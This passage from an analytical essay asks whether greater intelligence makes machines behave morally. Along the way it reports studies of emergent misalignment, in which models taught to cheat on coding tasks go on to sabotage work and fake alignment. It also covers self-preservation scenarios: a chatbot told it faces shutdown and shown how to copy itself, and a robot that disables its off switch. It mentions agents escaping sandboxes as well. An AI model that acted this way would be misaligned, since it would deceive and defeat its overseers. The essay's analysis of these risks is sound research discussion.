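Researchers have also found the same kind of spread in more realistic training. Sofroniew and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on the sort of programming tasks that companies use for training. The models went on to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share their trainers' aims, and sabotage work, including the code of the research project that was studying them.

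The most likely explanation is that the model imitates a type of character from human writing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was strongly linked to the hostile answers. In ordinary text, the same pattern responded to the words of morally dubious characters. Someone in human writing who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably unpleasant in other ways, so a model that learns to do the first may take on the other traits too. The OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues mention a related finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's usual assistant character is itself a blend of character types from pretraining.

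If this is right, emergent misalignment is a result about minds shaped by exposure to human culture. A system without that exposure would have no reason to connect careless code with contempt for humanity. Training it to write insecure code might do only that, or it might also have effects that nobody would think to look for.

### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

In emergent misalignment, a model's conduct changes while its capability stays roughly the same. Researchers can come closer to testing how capability affects conduct by using economists' games to compare models that reason at length before answering with models that answer straight away.

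Li and Shirado tested four families of models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In their public goods game, each of four players decides whether to put money into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gets back only half of her own contribution. They also used the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, and ran every model 100 times in each game.

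| Model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
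| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 93% | 32% |

In every family, the reasoning model was less cooperative and less generous. OpenAI's o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish a player who had treated a third party unfairly (59% against 98%). It mostly stopped making sacrifices for the group, but did not become hostile.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned about 3,900 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned about 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by taking advantage of their contributions. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less, while o1 contributed somewhat more.

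In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a more elaborate game. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out. Players could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone joined that group and contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed anything. The instructions explained the rules but did not tell the models what to aim for.

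| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |

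People in the experiment that inspired this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as the most generous model. The models without extended reasoning kept cooperation going mainly by rewarding one another, while people relied more on punishment.

These results count against the idea that more capable systems automatically cooperate more, and they resemble the human findings. The Spanish students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less in single-round games, as did the more intelligent participants at the London School of Economics. Li and Shirado took their title from a study in which people who decided quickly were more likely to contribute than people who took their time, though researchers still dispute what that finding means.

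The differences between developers are as striking as the effect of reasoning. Claude with extended thinking cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas, while DeepSeek-V3, without extended reasoning, cooperated in 3%. Knowing who trained a model would predict whether it cooperated in that game better than knowing whether it reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3 still gave away half the money in the dictator game and never free-rode in the longer game, so it was not consistently selfish.

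Comparing o1 with GPT-4o also doesn't isolate reasoning well, because the two models differ in their training. A better comparison varies how much a single model reasons, and the three available comparisons of this kind have conflicting results. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Extended thinking lowered Claude's cooperation in the same game by only six points. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6.

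Each of these comparisons has complications. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which largely determined its choice. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more on average but also free-rode more often. Its players earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed, probably because they spent so much on punishing one another.

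Reasoning models may also cooperate less because they treat the game as an exam question, which would have little to do with selfishness. Their developers train them heavily on problems with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-round public goods game is to contribute nothing. The tokens are also imaginary, so no person loses money when one copy of o1 doesn't share them with another. In the dictator game, where the selfish answer is even more obvious, the reasoning models still gave away between 28% and 42% of the money. The upper end of that range is close to what the more generous group of Spanish students gave.

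All the models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones with different training. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how current models would play. They do show that developers were able to make models better at reasoning without making them more cooperative.

### What a real test would need

None of these experiments shows what capability does in a mind without social motives. In the earlier model of conduct, *S* stood for the strength of those motives, from 0 in a mind with none to 1 in an ordinary human. Nobody knows where to place a language model on that scale. *S* might be close to 1 if the model's imitation of guilt and sympathy affects its conduct as much as the real feelings affect a human's, but close to 0 if that effect disappears as soon as honesty puts the model at a disadvantage. In the second case, the model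 would still seem kind in ordinary conversation. We would have to interpret the same experiment very differently in the two cases.

Developers also train their models to behave well, and they usually do more of this training as the models become more capable. If a company's new model is both better at mathematics and more honest than its old one, the company may have become better at teaching honesty, and the extra capability may have contributed nothing. Likewise, if the new model cheats more, the cause may be a reward that favoured cheating on programming tasks rather than its greater capability.

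Researchers can remove the influence of post-training by testing a model before that stage, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, but they cannot easily remove the influence of human text. The text from which a model learns about chemistry, law and software also shows how people apologise, keep promises and take revenge. Filtering out everything that reveals a social motive would leave very little history, fiction or conversation, and would probably make the model less capable.

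A system that learned entirely by reinforcement, with no human text, would be a better test. AlphaZero comes close, since it learned Go without studying human games and has no reward for anyone's approval. But it only plays board games, so it has never been able to help or harm anybody. Researchers would need a system that was equally free of human influence and could also deal with people, and at present the only systems that deal with people well are ones that learned from them.

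## Could reasoning produce moral motivation without these motives?

Nobody has yet built a system that deals well with people but has learned nothing from them. On one old view of ethics, we can still predict roughly how such a system would behave. If it reasoned well enough, it would work out how it ought to treat people and then want to treat them that way, even if it had never felt pity or guilt.

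If this is right, the four-step argument is much weaker. Intelligence alone would give a mind reason to behave well, so *b* in the earlier model, the slope in a mind without social motives, would be positive, at least at high levels of intelligence. Inferring from people to machines would then at least give the right direction for the relationship between intelligence and moral behavior.

### What would have to be true

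Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims that this view needs, and calls the combination a "tall order":

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them.
2. Moral cognitivism (in Häggström's sense): any sufficiently intelligent mind can find out which ones.
3. Moral internalism: a mind that knows what morality requires will act on it.

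Suppose a machine could profit by cheating a pensioner out of her house. If realism is false, people can still object to the fraud, but the machine has no independent moral fact to discover. It can know everything about what people approve of and still cheat her. If realism is true and cognitivism is false, the fraud is wrong but the machine may never find out, perhaps because only a creature that can suffer understands what is bad about suffering. If internalism is false, the machine may know that the fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

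*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) reports figures from a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Most specialists therefore don't accept both views, though this doesn't settle whether the views are correct.

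Even if all three claims are true, a moral machine might not treat people well, because we don't know what the moral truths are. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would spare the Milky Way. Some philosophers also believe that only the total amount of pleasure matters, but they love their children and would feel guilty about killing their neighbours. Their good conduct is therefore little evidence of how a mind would act if it held the theory but had no such feelings.

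### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives one of the best-known accounts of how reasoning could widen people's concern for others. He compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Thomas Hobbes, for example, once opened a copy of Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible, then followed the proof back through earlier theorems until he had to accept it. Likewise, the people who first counted things began a process that led to square roots and prime numbers, though none of them intended it.

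Singer thinks ethics began with animals that helped their relatives and returned favours. Once their descendants could talk, they had to justify their actions to one another. A woman who takes her neighbour's nuts but won't let him take hers has to explain the difference, and the group won't accept "because it benefits me". She needs a reason that could apply to anyone. But once she accepts that her interests count for no more than her neighbour's, she will struggle to say why her tribe's interests count for more than another tribe's, because "it's my tribe" is no better a reason than "it's me".

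Singer believes that this reasoning eventually leads to equal concern for the similar interests of every creature that can feel. One of his historical examples is a rule that once barred foreigners from inheriting property in many parts of Europe. France abolished the rule in 1790, brought it back a few years later for foreigners whose own countries did not let French citizens inherit, and dropped it again in 1819.

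According to Singer, any rational being could in principle see that its own interests matter no more than the similar interests of others. But his prediction that other species' standards would become impartial, even in a remote galaxy, is about beings that are social as well as rational. The woman starts to reason impartially because she needs her neighbours to agree with her. A machine that could take the nuts without asking anyone might never start to reason this way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom's similar point that members of an intelligent social species may care about loyalty and reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about either for its own sake.

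Impartiality also does not rule out a machine that wants only paperclips, because such a machine does not favour itself. It would melt down its own body if that produced more paperclips, and would want any other machine to do the same. Singer discusses a comparable position, that all people should pursue their own interests whatever the consequences. He admits that somebody could hold this view without contradiction and ignore every objection, but asks why any group of rational beings would adopt a principle that could be disastrous for all of them. This is a good question to put to people, because they want to avoid disaster, but the machine would mind a disaster only if it meant fewer paperclips.

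In 1981 Singer thought his argument didn't need objective moral truths. In an afterword written thirty years later, he decided it did. My interests are plainly one set among many, but the claim that they are *no more important* than anyone else's is a moral one, so it can't be true if no moral claims are true. The Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* mentions Singer's later conversion to moral realism.

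Singer also agrees with Hume that reason cannot produce action without some desire, and he proposes the desire to be consistent. People first reason impartially to justify themselves to others, then come to prefer acting that way, much as people who bought cars to get somewhere began going for Sunday drives for pleasure. The desire for consistency is not one of the four social motives, and it might well develop in anything that reasons.

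But Singer notices that a person can make self-interest their only principle and talk about fairness purely to impress people, which is hypocritical but consistent. He says most of us don't live like this because we have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to our community. So where consistency is not enough, he relies on something very like empathy and attachment. He adds that selfish lives tend to be unfulfilling, but his evidence for this also comes from human beings.

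### Can a mind reject its own goals?

People sometimes think about what they want and decide to want something else. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that writers on AI risk overlook this because they use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal. General intelligence is the broader human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. For instance, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

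Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that with general intelligence it could also reconsider its goals. They imagine a hugely improved Go program. In the usual account, it can work out that it would win more often if it bribed its opponents or killed everybody, yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

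Häggström replies that the program can consider any thought a person can, but need not accept it. More intelligent people are *less* likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means better for the program's own goal, keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when no game depends on the choice, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe that it is better.

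He then asks what would happen if a machine that wanted paperclips wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should almost never switch, because it would make fewer paperclips if it cared about ecosystems. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win and has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might end up playing for the other side. Häggström allows for unusual cases. If a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for the change, the first machine would agree, but only for the sake of paperclips.

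Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular. It assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a stable final goal of this sort, which is part of what his opponents deny. His argument also fits some machines better than others. If a language model has picked up many conflicting aims from human writing, it may, like a person, have several standards for judging each aim.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans revise their goals, but this has the same weakness as the studies of intelligence and conduct. A banker who gives up his career to nurse his father has reconsidered his goals, but he already loved his father. We can't tell from his case what he would have decided if he had loved nobody.

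Derek Parfit, another philosopher, invented a case that is harder for Häggström's side. A man cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. He has his facts right and is good at getting what he wants, yet he seems irrational. If his indifference is irrational, perhaps indifference to other people's pain is too, and a good enough reasoner would overcome both. But the man hates the pain when Tuesday comes, so he already has a concern that he could extend to future Tuesdays, while a mind that has never been bothered by any pain, its own or anyone else's, has no such concern to extend.

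### Does a moral belief have to motivate?

If the machine does discover that killing people is wrong, on Hume's view this belief will not motivate it to act unless it also has a relevant desire. Kant held that better reasoners see more clearly what is right and are more strongly motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon note that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs always came with some motivation, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh it.

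Dung is willing to assume a strong form of internalism, in which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, but he argues that this still offers no protection. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give wise moral advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges stealing to be wrong, since in their view a moral judgement must motivate. Perhaps he means only that other people call stealing wrong. Similarly, internalism implies that a machine never made a genuine moral judgement if it says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Dung observes that this "is not comforting", since internalism still allows for such a machine.

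Internalism, the view that a belief must motivate in order to count as moral, is much weaker evidence than it first appears that reasoning could produce moral motivation. If internalism is true, a machine could excel at ethics exams without having any moral beliefs, and if it is false, the machine could have moral beliefs and ignore them.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational or psychologically normal. A psychologically normal person presumably feels some empathy and guilt, so the version based on normality already assumes the social motives. It gives no reason to expect that moral judgements would motivate a mind without them.

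### Learning ethics along with everything else

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, offers a different route to a moral machine. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he argues that children learn right and wrong with the same general abilities they use to learn language and how objects behave. A baby needs to predict the people around her, so she learns to work out what they want and know. She later uses the same skill to tell an accident from an attack. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it unfair or too harmful. Children also have to start by trusting people, because a child who believed nobody until they had proved reliable would never get the evidence she needed.

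If ethical learning and other learning have a common source in this way, engineers may be unable to remove a machine's sensitivity to ethics without making it less intelligent. This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible rather than what is likely, but it would make the thesis much less worrying.

Railton offers as suggestive evidence that psychopathic people tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foresight. However, psychopathy has almost no overall correlation with intelligence scores, and Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. He replies that they take advantage of communities that more trusting people have built. A community made up entirely of manipulators would be bad at sharing knowledge, and much of human intelligence depends on sharing it. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn faster if they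 pooled their data than if each car kept its own for strategic advantage.

This is a good reason to expect capable machines to cooperate with others, but not necessarily with humans. Thousands of copies of one machine could trust one another completely and care as little about people as people care about crows. Railton speculates that humans would be more valuable to superintelligent machines as partners than as "peons or fodder". That may be true while people have something to offer, but it would not protect them from machines that could do everything better without them.

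Railton's machine also starts with more than intelligence. He suggests giving it curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, and letting it grow up among people. He doesn't think it needs feelings, since companies and governments can keep agreements without having any. But to make up for lacking empathy, it would have to give other people's goals some weight for their own sake. That could be an excellent way to build a machine, but it would supply a substitute for empathy, so it would be unclear how much of the machine's good behavior came from its intelligence.

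Dung gives some evidence that a machine's skill need not depend on its goals. With reinforcement learning, programmers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some programs have learned to score highly in video games by going round in circles forever. Dung leaves it open whether programmers could use such varied rewards to train a system with the broad abilities needed in the real world. If only certain rewards can produce those abilities, Railton could still be right.

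### People who help strangers on principle

Some people make sacrifices for strangers because they think it is right. Singer's main example is blood donation in Britain around 1980. More than a million people gave blood each year without pay. They got no priority if they later needed blood themselves, and never learned who received theirs. When Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given, fewer than 2% mentioned anything like self-interest.

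Singer thinks reasoning explains altruism toward strangers better than feeling does. A general fondness for strangers would put people at a disadvantage and bring them no benefit, so he argues that natural selection should have removed it. The ability to reason is far too useful to remove, even if it sometimes leads people to help strangers. Edward Westermarck, writing earlier in the twentieth century, thought moral concern widened because people's sympathies grew as their communities grew from villages into nations. Singer accepts that both explanations may be partly right.

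Some charitable giving is a purer case than blood donation. A woman might give a tenth of her salary to buy mosquito nets for children in a country she will never visit. She feels nothing in particular when she pays, but she believes that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives, and she gives for that reason. Reasoning may have overridden her evolved motives, which would have led her to spend the money on her own family, or it may have redirected them. She may already have pitied children in danger, and an argument convinced her that these children were no different. Or she may have wanted to be someone thoughtful people would admire, and the argument changed her idea of what they admire.

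If someone says an argument convinced her to give, it is hard to think of anything she could do to show whether reasoning alone motivated her or social motives also played a part. She might give in secret, but if Byrnes is correct about Approval Reward, imagined approval can motivate people when nobody is watching. Her lack of emotion wouldn't rule out social motives either, because a habit that began in pity can outlast the feeling. She can honestly report that the argument convinced her, but she may not know why it mattered to her.

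Researchers could compare how people with different levels of empathic concern respond to such arguments. If those with very little responded as readily as everyone else, sympathy would be a less plausible explanation. But they might still be acting from guilt, a wish for approval, or loyalty to friends who also give. To rule out all of these, researchers would need donors with no social motives. Nobody has found such people, either for this comparison or for the studies of intelligence and conduct.

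Reasoning ability also can't be the whole explanation for the blood donors. Singer reports that 94% of British people did not give blood, and he doesn't doubt that many of them reasoned as well as the donors. He thinks this is because the wish for consistency has to compete with older, often stronger desires. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how the competition would turn out in a mind with very different desires.

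### Psychopathy as a test

Intelligent psychopathic people don't conclusively refute the idea that moral knowledge motivates, even though some can explain exactly why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. An internalist can say that they don't sincerely believe the rules, and some of them may be too impulsive to act on the moral motives they have. A defender can also say that they aren't intelligent enough. If the argument for caring about strangers is as difficult as the hardest problems in mathematics, perhaps no human being has fully understood it. This reply protects the view from any human counterexample, but it also means that human donors can't be evidence for it.

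Psychopathic traits also complicate some of Singer's evidence that reason can overcome feeling. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a heavy stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people say that you shouldn't. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with reasoning among those who approved of pushing. Singer thinks that these people gave the answer a rational being would give. But Railton cites research in which people who approved of pushing scored higher on psychopathy scales, on average, and lower on altruism. So although some may have overcome a horror of killing the stranger by reasoning, others may have felt little horror to begin with.

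Most of Railton's students rejected pushing the man and said they would trust a roommate less for doing it. Most also expected to feel regret and shame if they had pushed him and then approached his family. Railton suggests that people judge such acts partly by imagining what others would think of them. If so, concern for status affects moral judgement itself, not only whether people act on it.

A much better test of whether reasoning can produce moral motivation without these motives would be an intelligent person with hardly any empathy or guilt who gave up a safe and profitable fraud because of a philosophical argument. One well-documented case would be stronger evidence than a large number of blood donors, though researchers would still have to check that he wasn't seeking admiration.

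## Would a mind without these motives also lack the causes of human cruelty?

A machine might lack the motives behind human cruelty, just as it might lack human kindness. A human swindler who feels no guilt may still want revenge on a former partner or enjoy frightening his staff. People also side with their own group against outsiders and fight over rank. These motives probably evolved along with the kinder ones, and nearly everyone in the studies of intelligence and conduct has them to some degree.

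This symmetry objection accepts the reasoning of the four-step argument and applies it to wrongdoing as well. The earlier model of conduct needs one more variable, *H*, for the strength of the hostile motives (vengefulness, hostility to outsiders and the wish to dominate). Like *S*, it runs from 0 in a mind that has none to 1 in an ordinary human:

*M* = *a* + *bI* + *cS* + *dIS* − *eH* − *fIH*

With *S* and *H* both equal to 1, researchers observe a slope of *b* + *d* − *f*. Suppose, to invent some figures, that *b* = 0, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2:

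| Mind | *S* | *H* | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Human with only the hostile motives | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Machine with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, intelligence makes people with the four social motives behave better, makes people without them behave worse, and makes no difference to how the machine behaves. Highly psychopathic people are probably more like the people without these motives than like the machine. Even a perfect study of them could mislead us about a machine, because they may still have the motives that make people cruel.

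### Motives that both help and harm

Kind and hostile motives are less distinct in real life than in the model. A father who loves his daughter may lie in court to keep her out of prison, and let an innocent man go there instead.

Byrnes suggests that compassion and spite come from the same brain circuit. In *Social drives 1*, he proposes that the circuit responds differently depending on whether a person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us:

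| | Not thinking about us | Thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: we want them to be happy | Approval Reward: we want them to like us |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: we want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: we want to pick a fight |

If this hypothesis is right, the same circuit makes a football fan wince when his own striker is injured and cheer when the other team's goalkeeper limps off. A mind without that circuit would lack both compassion and spite, and an engineer who copied it to make a machine compassionate might copy the spite too.

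Sympathy can also do harm when nobody is an enemy. Byrnes argues that people may avoid the discomfort of watching someone suffer by persuading themselves that the sufferer is unimportant, is not quite a person, or is really doing fine. He gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of sympathy failing. A slave owner with no empathy would not need these excuses. Sympathy can also lead people to override what someone wants, and Byrnes thinks it helped motivate lobotomies.

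People can gain status through generosity or force. Neighbours may defer to a doctor because they admire her and to a gang leader because they fear him. Byrnes attributes the search for prestige, the doctor's kind of status, mainly to Approval Reward, and the search for dominance mainly to a separate "drive to feel feared". In his view, a typical psychopathic person has very little Approval Reward, but the drive to feel feared may be strong or weak. Such a person might still seek admiration because it is useful. If the two drives are separate, losing the wish to be liked would not remove the wish to be feared, and a machine would have neither unless its design or training put it there.

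### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

The best-known argument that machines will not want to dominate us is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our primate ancestors used intelligence to win rank. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI systems never went through it, so Zador and LeCun expect machine intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

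Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the males occasionally fight over females. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain their different behavior. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

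This is good evidence that intelligence does not by itself create a desire for power. Pessimists can agree, because the orthogonality thesis also treats intelligence as a means of achieving goals, not a source of them. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but this compares human beings, who share social motives, so it cannot show how a mind without those motives would behave.

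According to the optimists described in *The Selfish Machine*, intelligent aliens might share our selfishness and hunger for power because they would have evolved, but machines that we build need not. Language models don't fit this contrast neatly, because they learned from human writing, including its villains.

In later statements, LeCun relies less on machines lacking evolved drives and more on what engineers will build into them. According to Futurism, he said that evolution gave humans drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants will have only the drive to submit. When Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun replied that he had long advocated something similar. TechSpot reports that he wants designers to build in submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler rules, such as not running people over.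 That plan may be sensible, but the machine's safety would then depend on substitutes for the social motives, and someone would have to make those substitutes work.

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the scientist in charge, and says that "we will still be their boss". The comparison is reassuring partly because research assistants are human. A doctoral student usually wants her degree and her supervisor's good opinion, and would feel bad about taking his laboratory from him.

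### Seeking power without wanting it

A machine might also take power without any wish to dominate, simply because power is useful. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this argument in 2008 and 2012, and the philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out its parts. In brief:

1. An agent has some final goal and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
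2. For most final goals, it helps to stay switched on, to keep the same goal and to gain resources.
3. So the agent will tend to do these things unless something else it wants outweighs them.
4. Before they release a very capable agent, developers will find it hard to be confident that they have trained this tendency out of it.
5. A superhuman agent that seeks power could do catastrophic harm, either in gaining power or in using it.

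Philosophers call the aims in the second step convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because they are means to other goals, and convergent because agents with very different final goals would share them.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had with Zador and LeCun about their article. Russell gave the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses the button, even though it has no hatred, ambition or instinct to survive.

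LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot, any more than they would build a car without brakes. The arithmetic partly supports him. If the designer subtracts *k* points for harming the human, pressing the button is worth 1 − *k*, so any penalty above 0.01 would stop the robot.

But the penalty covers only the harm the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for hurting people could still lock the door or hide its off switch. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that this was also something to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many such exceptions to list.

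LeCun thought people could correct mistakes as they appeared. He pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Facebook could change the objective because its software did not resist. If the argument from instrumental goals is right, we shouldn't count on that in a more capable agent.

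LeCun also argued that societies have corrected people's values for millennia through upbringing, law and the desire for social acceptance. This evidence also comes from creatures with social motives. Byrnes thinks institutions work because nearly everyone takes pride in following norms and is willing to punish those who don't. Honest police officers can catch a few corrupt ones, but no society has had to manage with police, judges and thieves who are all indifferent to the rules. LeCun's stronger point is that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, which no parent can do to a child.

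LeCun has not changed his mind since. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he considers such incidents entirely preventable. His explanation fits fairly well with the argument from instrumental goals, which predicts that an agent can do harm just by pursuing the task it was given.

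Hinton interprets another experiment as a sign that chatbots "want to survive like we do". But Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They also gave it an email saying that the company no longer shared this aim and was therefore shutting the chatbot down, and explaining how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Hinton defended his view by saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will see the need to survive. That may be true, but an agent told to ignore everything else is a poor test of how strongly ordinary agents would act on that need.

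### How much does the argument predict?

Tarsney tries to make the second step precise by asking what an agent would do if its goals were chosen at random. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. The first lets it have either outcome A or outcome B, and the second lets it have only outcome C. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the first door is the better choice two times out of three. If the first door led to 99 possible outcomes and the second to only one, the first would be better 99% of the time.

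Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and that the claim predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In other situations it may predict little, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. An agent choosing between controlling a bank and controlling a newspaper might choose either, depending on what it wants. Tarsney also uses random goals to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, but developers don't choose goals at random, and we may know more about a system that people have trained for a purpose.

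The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the main recent criticism. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

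The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Thorstad is right that a thing's usefulness is not enough to make an agent pursue it no matter what. But his example depends on motives that the machine might lack. A man who wanted only money, and was sure of getting away with it, would have no such reason to refrain from robbing the bank. Thorstad could reply that a machine might have other goals that hold it back, and that it is up to the pessimists to show otherwise.

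Pessimists usually answer that training often produces the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees, but thinks most such errors would be minor. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a faulty goal but do little damage. A machine would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about humans losing control, or so much about something else that their loss of control hardly mattered to it. Known errors are much less serious. One simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

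He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence against the idea that a capable model will interpret its instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do when it had something to gain, as the blackmail experiment with Claude suggests.

### What each side has to add

In the extended model, the behavior of a machine with neither kind of motive depends only on *a* and *b*. Human studies don't reveal either number, so they aren't evidence that such a machine would be dangerous or that it would be safe.

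To reach their conclusion, pessimists must also assume that a very capable agent will by default pursue some goal hard enough to sacrifice people's interests to it, and that developers will not reliably prevent this. If both assumptions hold, *b* is probably negative, because a more capable agent would be better at taking what people need.

Optimists could add the premise that only an agent with a drive to dominate would do great harm, but Russell's robot is a good reason to reject it, because the robot has no such drive and still harms someone. Optimists would do better with the premise that developers can give machines goals that include enough concern for people, and can keep those goals in place as the machines become more capable. LeCun now relies mainly on this premise. It is a claim about engineering, and the kindness of intelligent people and the absence of testosterone in computers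 do little to support it.

The two sides may also disagree about how sure they need to be. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who tried to summarise the 2019 debate, suspected that Zador and LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of giving machines the right values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human survival.
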